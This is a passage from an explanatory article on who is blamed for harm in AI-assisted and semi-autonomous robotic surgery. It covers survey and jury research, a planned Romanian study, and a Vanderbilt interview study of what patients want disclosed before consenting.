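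Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, proposed standard levels of autonomy to make responsibility clearer. These levels would help set broad rules, such as how much testing a robot needs, but would be less useful after an accident, since control may pass between the person and the robot many times in one operation. Investigators would learn more from a timed record of who was in control, what the robot displayed and, in a blended system, how much weight the person's and the robot's inputs each had.

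### Whom do people blame?

*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on who is held responsible for harm in AI-assisted care. In surveys, the public mostly blamed physicians, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. In experiments, mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care. Institutions received more blame after an incident involving AI unless the clinician had visibly engaged with the system's output.

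That last result gives hospitals an incentive to have the surgeon press "confirm" before every step, even if she has no time to consider what she is confirming. This could protect the hospital by recording her as an engaged supervisor, but it would not make the patient safer. According to ethical work cited by Dina and colleagues, the clinician should take a real part in the reasoning rather than hold only a nominal veto.

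Researchers plan to test how blame shifts as AI does more of the planning for facial surgery. About 300 Romanian adults will read four descriptions, ranging from software that analyses scans to software that writes a plan the surgeon rarely changes. After each one, they will divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable uncertainty. The researchers expect blame to move from the surgeon towards the developer, but they published their study plan in September 2026, before collecting the data.

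### What patients want to know before they agree

A patient under anaesthetic can't object when the surgeon hands control to the robot, so she has to agree beforehand. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) asked 50 adults what would matter to them. All had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, and 23 knew that a robot had been involved. The researchers interviewed them by video call between April and July 2025, usually for 45 to 60 minutes, with 32 open questions and seven closed ones.

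Of the 50, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Willingness was 43% for letting the robot control the instruments (46% in the paper's summary) but only 14% for letting it make decisions that could leave the patient disabled. People were also more comfortable with a robot removing an appendix than with one operating on a brain.

Nearly all respondents wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, yet 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments. "High" meant more than an equal share, so some respondents must have given both the surgeon and the robot more than half the control of the instruments, which is impossible for any single movement. They may have been picturing delegation, in which the robot moves the instruments and the surgeon can overrule it.

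The researchers also gave participants a list of 18 topics and asked which they would need to know about before consenting.

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgical team will use the robot | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| What kind of control the robot will have | 78% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
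| Alternatives to using a robot | 74% |
| Limits of the robot's abilities | 60% |

Some participants compared the robot to a trainee, and would expect the surgeon to disclose the part either one played in an operation. All participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, although some saw that robots could bring surgery to places with few surgeons. These two aims conflict if the only available specialist is in another city. A local surgeon who could take over might satisfy most patients, but the study did not cover that arrangement.

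The sample limits how far these results apply. Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part, and all came from one hospital. Even with a random sample of 50, a result of 56% would be compatible with a true figure from about 42% to 69%. The participants were not deciding about a real operation. The interviewers also began by describing several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery and avoided the term "AI", which may have made people more willing.

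The list of 18 topics did not include payments from the robot's maker to the surgeon, though a patient who relies on her surgeon to judge when a robot is good enough would have reason to ask about them. The surgeon in the two TruDi lawsuits had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to the system. These payments do not show that his judgement was wrong.
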